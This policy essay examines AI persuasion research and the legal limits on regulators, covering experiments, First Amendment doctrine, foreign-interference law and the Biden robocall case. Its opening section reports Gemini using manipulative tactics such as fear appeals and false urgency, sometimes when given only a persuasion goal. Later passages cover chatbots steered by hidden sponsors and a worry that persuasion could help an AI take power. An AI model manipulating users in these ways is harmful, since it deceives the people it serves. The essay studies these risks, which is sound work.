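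In the policy conversations, another AI model checked Gemini's replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment experiment, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences more often. On supplements, the version given only the goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

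Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The results also varied by country, and Indian participants usually differed from both British and American ones. A developer that tested only British volunteers on policy questions could badly misjudge how its model would affect savers in India.

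All the harm was artificial, because the funds, supplements and charities did not exist and the stakes were small bonuses. King (2026) cautions in Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### Personal data

Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference in the *Science* study. Some models received the participant's earlier opinion and the reasons for it, and others were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The question is not fully settled, because Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive.

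This evidence counts against Green's view that personal data is what makes modern persuasion dangerous, and the assumption behind GoLaxy's profiles. But nobody in these experiments had spent months confiding in the chatbot. If the teacher had told it that she lost her savings, that detail could help it persuade her far more than her age would. Data can also help an operator decide whom to approach. The experiments did not test this because the researchers supplied the audience.

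### Getting people to act

People who report a different opinion on a scale may not vote or spend money differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after a conversation of about seven minutes. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral chat in one experiment, and 19.7 points higher in another.

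The chatbot changed opinions most, but got the fewest signatures, when it was instructed to supply information. It changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and raised signing mainly among those who did. A developer that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree.

The result for donations was similar. In the study with canvassers, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect.

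*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the coin dealer's case. The researchers let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot, and had some of the chatbots push sponsored titles. Persuasion changed which books people picked, but it did not make them significantly more likely to swap their book for a dollar, so an agency looking for dissatisfied customers might find none.

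### From points to votes

In September 2026 the researchers who had tested the debaters and canvassers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on leaving the alliance, one million people vote, and the foreign state's chatbot argues for leaving. A rough estimate of the votes it changes needs several assumptions:

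- Exposure: 50,000 voters, or 5%, each have one conversation like those in the experiments.
- Initial effect: the chatbot moves their opinions by 12.9 points.
- Decay: about 39% of the effect remains after a month, as in the *Science* study, and 1.9 points remain after ten months.
- Conversion: opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone moves by the same amount, and people vote according to which side of 50 they are on. Each point then moves 1% of the 50,000 across the line.
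- Opposition: nobody runs a chatbot for the other side.

| Time from conversation to vote | Average shift | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 12.9 points | 6,450 | 12,900 votes |
| One month | About 5 points | About 2,500 | About 5,000 votes |
| Ten months | 1.9 points | 950 | 1,900 votes |

The result after a month would be enough to change the outcome of a referendum closer than 50.25% to 49.75%. Even if the other assumptions held, the ten-month figure could be anywhere from 200 to 1,650 switches because of statistical uncertainty.

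The least certain assumption is how many people talk to the chatbot. If only 5,000 do, every result falls by 90%. The results halve on a polarised question with half as many people near the midpoint. Choices between well-known candidates may also be harder to change. With the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues found among likely Trump voters, the same-day figure would be 1,950.

The effect of a single conversation mostly fades within a few months, which gives some support to the American states that regulate political deepfakes only in the last few months before a vote. But this is a poor reason to ignore a chatbot that talks to the same people every week, because nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or strengthen it.

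### Would anyone listen?

Simon accepts the laboratory results but thinks getting people's attention is the bigger obstacle. The researchers paid participants to talk about politics, whereas at home those people could watch football instead. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that research has focused too much on how much a message persuades each person and too little on how many people see it. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

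The effect could also be smaller when people choose whether to talk to a chatbot. In the *Science* study, the average shift was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed and 9.4 among all participants. If a campaign's chatbot mostly attracts people who already like the candidate, it will reach few of the people whose opinions it could change.

That objection is weaker for actions, because the petition experiment found the largest effects among existing supporters, and a campaign can win by getting its own side to donate and turn out. Participants in the *Science* study could also stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average. This suggests some real interest, although people who sign up for paid surveys may be unusually patient.

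A little evidence comes from outside paid surveys. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Their draft paper reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers abandoned publication after an outcry over the lack of consent. The users had chosen to read these arguments, but they had gone to the forum looking for a debate, so the result is weak evidence about people who avoid politics.

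Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, the 2,500 switches in the referendum would cost $120,000 to $187,500 with AI and $250,000 with traditional methods. The saving would be useful but would not transform a well-funded campaign.

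In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks today's systems persuade within the human range, but worries that they could soon go well beyond it and that this ability could help an AI system take power from people. The experiments cannot show whether this will happen, but the AI's advantage over debaters disappeared at human speed, which suggests that it had found no irresistible form of argument.

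The sceptics are most convincing about an operator who has to attract strangers to a new political chatbot. They are less so about an assistant that millions of people already consult, because its developer has their attention before politics comes up. Officials would learn most about the new chatbot from its operator's spending and advertising, and about the established assistant from its instructions and behaviour.

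### What agencies could do with the results

Agencies mostly count removed accounts, lost money or campaign spending, none of which shows whether anyone changed their mind. Each institution could still use some of the experimental results:

| Experimental result | Who could use it | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| How far a model moves opinions, compared with skilled people | Developers and the AI Office, when setting a threshold | An estimate of how many people operators will reach |
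| How often a model manipulates without being told to | Authorities enforcing the AI Act's ban | Evidence of distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| How many claims are false, and whether chatbots change what people buy | The FTC and European consumer authorities | A link to a purchase or to a company's promises |
| How many people sign or donate | Election regulators, and military planners who measure success by changed behaviour | Evidence about the operator's actual audience |
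| How much of the effect remains after months | Legislators deciding how long before a vote the rules should start | Tests of repeated conversations |

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether warnings protect people from a persuasive chatbot. Some participants read a general warning before talking with the chatbot, and in one experiment others also learned its specific motives. The brief warning gave some protection. Research cited in the study of expert persuaders found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. These results give regulators some reason to prefer telling users what a chatbot is trying to do over telling them only that it is a machine.

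An agency that can demand records could also combine them with an experiment. Suppose the FTC obtained the coin dealer's hidden instructions and conversation logs. Researchers could give the same instructions to a chatbot, have informed volunteers talk to it and make choices with pretend money, and compare those choices with those of people who talked to a neutral chatbot. The logs would show how many customers had similar conversations. Multiplying that number by the difference in choice rates between the two groups would give a rough estimate of how many decisions the dealer's chatbot had changed, including those of customers who never complained.

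## How free-speech law and the foreign-domestic line limit each agency

Even if an agency knew how many decisions a chatbot had changed, it would still need a law allowing it to respond. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what such a law can do, because it forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Political speech has the strongest protection, commercial speech has less, and fraud has almost none. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, although Americans have some right to hear them.

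### One sentence, four speakers

Suppose all four versions of the chatbot tell the teacher, "The people in charge let your bank fail, and they would let it happen again."

This is political speech when it comes from the campaign. A law that punished the campaign for the content of its message would face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The campaign wouldn't lose this protection merely because its message was wrong. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which ICLE discusses in its comments to the FTC, the Supreme Court sided with a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The main opinion rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements.

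The sentence becomes commercial speech when the coin dealer's chatbot uses it to sell coins. Under the *Central Hudson* test of 1980, the government may ban misleading advertising outright. It may restrict truthful advertising if the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't much broader than necessary. If the dealer stops selling and argues that gold should be tax-free, the sentence becomes political speech, whatever the dealer hopes to gain. Without a sale, the FTC no longer has the basis for its authority, and the Constitution protects the conversation more strongly.

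When the fraudster uses the sentence, it is part of a scheme to take the teacher's money. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, but the government has to prove more than a false statement. In a 2003 case about charity fundraisers, the Supreme Court warned that simply calling something fraud "will not carry the day". Here, the fraudster deliberately lies about a material fact by presenting a sham investment account as real, and the teacher loses money as a result, so prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the remark about the bank was false.

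The foreign state has the weakest free-speech claim. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But the teacher has rights as a listener. Christian Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the court struck down a law that made people ask for foreign "communist political propaganda" before the post office would deliver it. The recipients won on the basis of their own rights, without having to defend those of the foreign governments that had sent it. Congress can therefore penalise the foreign state more easily than it can stop the teacher from receiving that state's arguments.

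### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All this assumes that a chatbot's words count as speech, which American courts have not settled. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a companion chatbot. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the company compared its AI characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she declined at that early stage to rule that the chatbot's words were speech, and she let claims about the product's design proceed. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed her decision.

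A Georgia judge took a different approach that same month in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about ChatGPT falsely describing a radio host as an embezzler. She ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, including a fault standard that comes from the First Amendment, so she didn't need to decide whether the output was protected speech. The dispute over free-speech protection has continued in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed there, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

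AI companies' best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social-media companies' choices about which posts to carry as expression. The ACLU (2026) argues that developers make similar choices when they decide what a model should say, what tone it should use and which sources it should rely on. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether that reasoning holds when an algorithm makes the choices.

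In August 2026 a federal judge drew a related distinction, finding that personalised feeds for minors were a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the distinction protects a company's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one. If courts applied it to chatbots, a system that simply learned what persuaded the teacher might get less protection than one that followed its developer's written editorial policy.

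Dobson Santiago would protect a chatbot's ideas and let governments regulate its design, but he concedes that the two are often the same. In the teacher's case, a rule against storing her fears concerns design, and a rule against mentioning her lost savings concerns content. A rule against using her fears to choose arguments falls in between. Laws that regulate the tool can still face constitutional challenges. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged as unconstitutional.

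### The deepfake rulings

The fullest judicial reasoning about AI and elections comes from a case about deepfakes. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he found several faults in the law:

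- It punished deepfakes that could harm a candidate and left alone those that could help one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
- It applied when harm was only "reasonably likely", whereas fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was injured.
- Anyone who received a deepfake could sue, even if it had done them no harm.
- California had not shown that fact-checking, education and existing laws on defamation and privacy would fail.

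Mendez suggested that a narrower law might survive if it covered lies about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidated voters or interfered with voting. Such a law could apply if the teacher's chatbot gave her the wrong election date, but not if it frightened her into voting for someone.

The judge's confidence in fact-checking is the most debatable part of the ruling. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law, argues in its *Kohls v. Bonta Amicus Brief* (2025) that replying to a falsehood is less effective when people cannot easily tell it from the truth. The problem is worse in a private conversation, because nobody else hears the claim or can correct it.

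Mendez had also ruled that August against AB 2655, which required large platforms to deal with election deepfakes. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Legal Newsline notes that he did not decide the First Amendment question. That ruling may not help a chatbot company, since its own system writes the answers.

Courts have also ruled against laws in other states. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January for discriminating by content and speaker. In September, another judge found a Montana law likely unconstitutional even though it only required disclaimers on negative political advertisements containing AI-generated material, according to *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026). *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey,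 2026) reports that the order protected only one former legislator and a political committee.

Minnesota's ban is still in force, but no court has found it constitutional. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared one, asked for an order suspending the ban. An appeals court refused in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Chief Judge Colloton, 2026) because the law didn't cover Kohls's videos, which he labelled as parody, and because Franson had voted for the law and then waited more than 16 months to seek the order.

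The state's expert in that case argued that replying to deepfakes was not enough, but his declaration cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, and the trial judge excluded the declaration. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page kept by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the case is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by Musk's X Corp. In that challenge, the judge has rejected X's argument under Section 230. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota asked her in September to dismiss the rest, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution.

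### Asking a company to act

Officials who cannot ban a message might ask a company to remove it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social-media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to censor posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing, meaning they hadn't shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to a court order. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that the majority found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. Platforms had long removed false posts on their own initiative, so the users could not show that the government was responsible.

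The court therefore never decided where persuasion by officials becomes coercion. It had stated the basic rule a month earlier in *NRA v. Vullo*, which is that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it to suppress somebody else's speech.

The Trump administration settled the *Murthy* plaintiffs' case in March 2026 with a ten-year consent decree (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Consent Decree*). The decree bars CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from coercing social-media companies to remove content (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*). According to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*, it protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and posts by Missouri and Louisiana officials, on five platforms, and lets the agencies contact the companies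 without coercing them.

People disagree about what the settlement proves. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits* (2026) cites a trial court's finding that officials had probably caused some plaintiffs to lose their accounts. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* describes the settlement as a win manufactured by a government that agreed with the people suing it.

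Under both the Supreme Court's decision and the settlement, CISA could still tell an AI company that a foreign state had rented its model and leave the company to decide what to do. But an official can't easily predict whether a court will treat a firm request as a threat, so cautious agencies have a reason to stay silent even when they could lawfully speak.

### The FTC's draft and the First Amendment

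The FTC's draft statement on steering AI outputs involves both commercial speech, such as a company's advertisement for an "objective" assistant, and political speech, such as the assistant's opinion of an alliance. ICLE accepts that the FTC can police false advertising, but warns that if an agency judged the answers themselves, it would have to decide whether vast numbers of statements are true.

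ICLE also thinks the FTC was right to rely on deception rather than unfairness, because an unfairness case about inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury. This objection is weaker in the coin dealer's case, where the speech is a sales pitch and the injury is lost money. The FTC might still use unfairness against a truthful but manipulative seller, but it couldn't use it against a political campaign.

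The ACLU regards the draft's concern with "undisclosed ideological objectives" as an attempt to rebalance opinion, a goal the Supreme Court rejected in *Moody*. It doubts that disclosure would solve the problem, because under the draft the FTC would decide whether a disclosure is prominent enough to change users' expectations. Courts have also rejected laws that forced platforms to state their views on contested subjects. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but urges the agency to show restraint with its own powers.

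The draft's legal basis is strongest where a company makes a specific promise and secretly breaks it. If the teacher's assistant came with a promise that it had no hidden political instructions, the FTC could disprove that by producing the instructions, without deciding whether the alliance was worth the money. A vaguer slogan would be harder to challenge. ICLE thinks a court might dismiss the claim that Grok is "truth-seeking" as mere sales talk. An order to correct the advertising would also be easier to defend than an order to change the assistant's political answers.

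### Foreignness as a trigger

When a message has a foreign sponsor, the government can act against the money, ownership or secrecy behind it even where it could not ban the message itself. For example, in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on election spending by foreign nationals, but read it as covering only spending to support or oppose candidates, not spending to argue about issues. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision. On that reading, the ban would not cover a foreign state's chatbot that criticised an alliance without mentioning a candidate.

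In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data, and did not decide whether fear of covert manipulation would have been enough to justify the law.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) targets secrecy. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. If the foreign state hired an American firm to run the teacher's chatbot, the firm would probably have to register. If the state ran the chatbot itself from abroad, there might be nobody in the United States who had to register.

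Enforcement has also narrowed. In the February 2025 memo that disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA, and under a related law against secretly acting as a foreign government's agent, to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" by foreign government actors. She told the department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. The duty to register didn't change, but a consultant who secretly ran a foreign chatbot now has less reason to fear prosecution. Critics of the old policy have a fair point that FARA is broad and vague enough to threaten charities and campaigners with innocent foreign links.

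Prosecutors can use sanctions and money-laundering laws against a foreign influence operation without showing that any of its posts were false. When the Justice Department disrupted the Kremlin-backed bot farm in July 2024, it based its case on the operators' purchase of American web domains. It alleged that Russia's security service had violated sanctions by acquiring the domains and had broken money-laundering law by paying for them from abroad. However, the main sanctions statute stops the president from using it to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", and an operator with its own servers and an open-weight model might need to buy very little in the United States.

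Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant engaged in prohibited conduct, that the conduct was linked to a foreign power, and that the defendant intended or was reckless about causing an effect such as manipulating how people take part in elections or harming the country's interests. Prohibited conduct includes misrepresentation, which can mean lying about who is speaking or presenting true information misleadingly.

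The British offence would fit the foreign state's chatbot better than any American law does, because the chatbot hides its sponsor and damage to an alliance could count as harm to national interests. Police would still need to find a suspect they could arrest. Britain also makes online platforms assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to commit the offence, so the law can have some effect without a prosecution.

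### Hidden sponsors and sincere believers

Laws that depend on a foreign link are hardest to use against the operators who conceal it best. An investigator may need bank records or private messages to prove who is paying for a chatbot, but may need some evidence of foreign involvement before obtaining them. Without that evidence, the operator looks like an American group with unpopular opinions and has the same legal protections. Even the EEAS, which specialises in investigating foreign influence operations, could not attribute most of the 2025 incidents it examined.

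Local participants make the problem harder. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee media company, which hired popular American commentators. Several said they hadn't known about the Russian money. Prosecutors could charge the people who hid the payments, but commentators who expressed sincere opinions without knowing who was paying them had committed no crime by doing so.

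If the teacher comes to agree with the foreign chatbot and repeats its argument to her friends without being paid, FARA doesn't apply, because she isn't acting at the foreign state's request. She also hasn't misrepresented anything under British law, and the First Amendment fully protects her speech. If a thousand people do the same, a researcher may be able to trace their wording back to the chatbot, but the government can't treat them as foreign agents.

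This protects people from having their opinions dismissed as foreign propaganda. For example, many Americans had complained about data centres and electricity prices before the Chinese accounts took up the subject. The same protection also makes an influence operation hardest to stop once it has succeeded.

### Europe's balancing test

European judges rank speech less rigidly than American judges do. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information "regardless of frontiers". It also allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security or protecting other people's rights. Judges strongly protect political speech but weigh it against those purposes.

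The EU's General Court struck a similar balance in July 2022, when it upheld the suspension of RT France's broadcasts after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It accepted that the ban restricted free expression, but found it proportionate because the Russian state controlled the channel, the channel supported the war, and the ban was temporary. An American court would be much less likely to uphold such an order against a broadcaster operating in the United States. European judges don't require governments to take every available measure against foreign interference, though. In *Bradshaw and Others v. United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's response to alleged Russian election interference had not violated the right to free elections.

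Much of Europe's legislation also puts duties on systems and platforms, so regulators do not have to pursue each speaker. The Regulatory Review notes that the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms give approved researchers access to data, which no American law requires. The AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply whether a chatbot is influencing a purchase or a vote, so an authority does not have to decide first whether the chatbot's words are commercial or political.

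This flexibility has drawbacks. An official has to decide what counts as manipulative, and a court may not review the decision until long after a vote. Platforms may remove lawful posts to avoid large fines. Some European rules, such as the restriction on non-EU sponsors before elections, still apply only to foreign actors, and a hidden sponsor can evade them as easily as similar American rules.

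### Safeguard or blind spot

Civil-liberties groups regard the American limits as a safeguard. The EFF warns that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. These warnings have some force because officials from both parties have accused each other of using government to control online speech, and any power to police manipulation would pass to whoever won the next election. In the experiments, chatbots persuaded people largely by supplying facts, so a ban on unusually effective persuasion would also catch many accurate arguments.

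First Amendment protection doesn't make AI companies immune from liability. Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the law can still punish output the amendment doesn't protect, such as defamation.

Critics think these exceptions miss the most effective manipulation. The campaign's chatbot could exploit the teacher's fear for months using only true statements, which would be neither fraud nor defamation. Her friends and the opposing candidate couldn't respond with more speech, the usual answer to bad political speech, because they would never hear the conversation. Dobson Santiago cites scholars, including Jack Balkin, who fear that companies will escape ordinary regulation by presenting their products as speech.

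The civil-liberties argument is stronger against rules that make officials judge opinions than against rules on concealment. An official can check whether a chatbot has named its sponsor without deciding whether its argument is fair. The Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclosure for political advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010), although it had protected an anonymous pamphleteer in 1995. Requiring every paid political chatbot to name its sponsor would be less selective than Montana's rule for negative advertisements, and might have a better chance in court. But it would not stop a campaign that gave its name from using true statements to frighten someone for an hour.

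## Cases that fall between the categories

Free-speech law rules out some responses to AI persuasion, and an agency may also be unable to act because a case doesn't fit the agency's risk category. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each category, mainly for the United States and the EU.

| Category | Who may act | On what trigger | With what powers | By what measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
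| Cybersecurity | CISA, prosecutors, the EEAS, security teams at platforms and AI companies | Unauthorised access, a threat to critical infrastructure, or coordinated fake accounts | Warnings, technical help, prosecution; companies can close accounts | Accounts removed, time to detection, reach |
| Military and intelligence | Cyber Command, the NSA, the CIA | A foreign adversary | Spying, disrupting servers abroad, influencing foreign audiences | Whether a chosen audience changed its behaviour |
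| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general, European consumer authorities | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Demands for documents, orders, penalties, some refunds | Money lost, decisions distorted |
| Elections | The FEC, state officials, European national authorities | A candidate, a ballot question or a date | Disclosure rules, civil penalties, in some states takedown orders or prosecution | Spending, labels, reach |
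| Model safety | Developers, the EU's AI Office, national authorities | A highly capable model on the EU market, or manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Tests, demands for documents, restrictions, withdrawal, fines | Changes in belief or behaviour during tests |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which achieved the most in the first case, is not in the table. It regulates telephone and broadcasting services, and Congress did not have AI persuasion in mind when it gave the agency its powers.

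### A president's voice on the telephone

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters in about an hour. The recorded voice sounded like President Biden and told them to "save your vote for the November election", as if they could not also vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and hired a street magician to make the recording with AI for $150. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how he also made the calls appear to come from a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

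The FCC based its case on the false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act bans knowingly sending false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, whatever the call is about. The FCC had to show that Kramer made false statements about something important, knew they were false and meant to deceive people, but not that anyone believed him. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it verified, then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was serious. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, settled separately for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

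The criminal case depended on whether the primary counted as an election and Biden as a candidate. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that Kramer faced 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, but the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. According to the Associated Press's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), the defence argued that the vote was therefore a meaningless straw poll, and that Kramer could not have impersonated a candidate because Biden had not declared his candidacy and the message never gave Biden's name. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count in June 2025.

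Three voters and the League of Women Voters were more successful in civil court, where they needed to show only that their claims were more likely true than not. They sued under the Voting Rights Act, a federal law on recorded calls and two state election laws. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated their factual allegations as true. *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter, although all three had recognised the fake and voted anyway. A judge ordered the payments that November and banned Kramer from repeating the conduct nationwide.

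The ruling is a weak precedent because nobody argued Kramer's side and the court assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. The League of Women Voters nevertheless calls it a critical precedent.

The FEC could have applied its ban on impersonating a rival only if Kramer had been acting for a candidate. He had done other work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. But Kramer said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls, and the campaign denied any involvement.

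### How the agencies worked together

Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls. The Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms consortium that follows illegal calls back from company to company, found that many of Kramer's calls had entered the network through Lingo. Lingo named the firm that had sent it the calls, and that firm's answers led to Kramer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told other phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't act within 48 hours.

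New Hampshire's attorney general and a task force of state attorneys general sent their own demands the same day to the firm that had passed the calls to Lingo. State and FCC investigators later interviewed Kramer together. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the voters' lawsuit, according to In Compliance Magazine. An FCC statement on the case called the cooperation between state, federal and industry partners "key".

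The overlap helped because each law applied to something different: a false number, a recorded voice, a missing disclosure or an attempt to intimidate voters. Kramer's conduct met several of these conditions, so his acquittal did not end the matter. Phone companies also keep records of who sent them each call, so a call can be traced back through them. If the retired teacher had received the same message from a chatbot, there would have been no false number and no chain of phone companies to follow.

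But Kramer has refused to pay. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) quotes him dismissing the civil suit as a publicity stunt, and he has also rejected the FCC's fine. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains why he can refuse the fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues for the money and wins, with a right to a new jury trial. The department has five years from the FCC's order to sue, until September 2029 in Kramer's case, and it may decline to. It sued an earlier robocaller, Scott Rhodes, eight months after the FCC fined him, and reports that a court ordered him to pay $9.9 million.

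### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X showed a man who said he was a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The man falsely accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported the next day that the real former student, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the man in the video.

More than 850,000 people saw the likely AI-generated video before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

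Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview in Google Search all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. A good answer would have said that the accusation came from an unverified video and that the supposed accuser denied making it. Brandt argues that the chatbots gave Russia's content "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She also suggests they help it reach a much broader audience, but that is harder to accept because nobody outside the companies knows how many users asked.

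Brandt blames a "data void", a period when little reliable information exists about a new claim. Two other tests support her explanation, although at first they seem to contradict each other:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well in August. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, all of them corrected the question.
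- The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers.

Fact-checkers had already dealt with the false claims in NPR's test, while the other test deliberately used topics that journalists had barely covered. The Talarico accusation was more like the topics in the second test, at least on its first day.

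Several bodies had some power over the people who made the video. Texas's 30-day ban on deceptive deepfakes was in force, but prosecutors would have needed a suspect they could bring to court. The federal ban on foreign election spending covers attacks on candidates, but the FEC lacked the quorum to enforce it. Cyber Command could have disrupted the group's servers without necessarily telling anyone. CISA had no broken voting system to repair. Four days earlier, it and the FBI had issued a general alert about AI-powered attacks on election officials and voters, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

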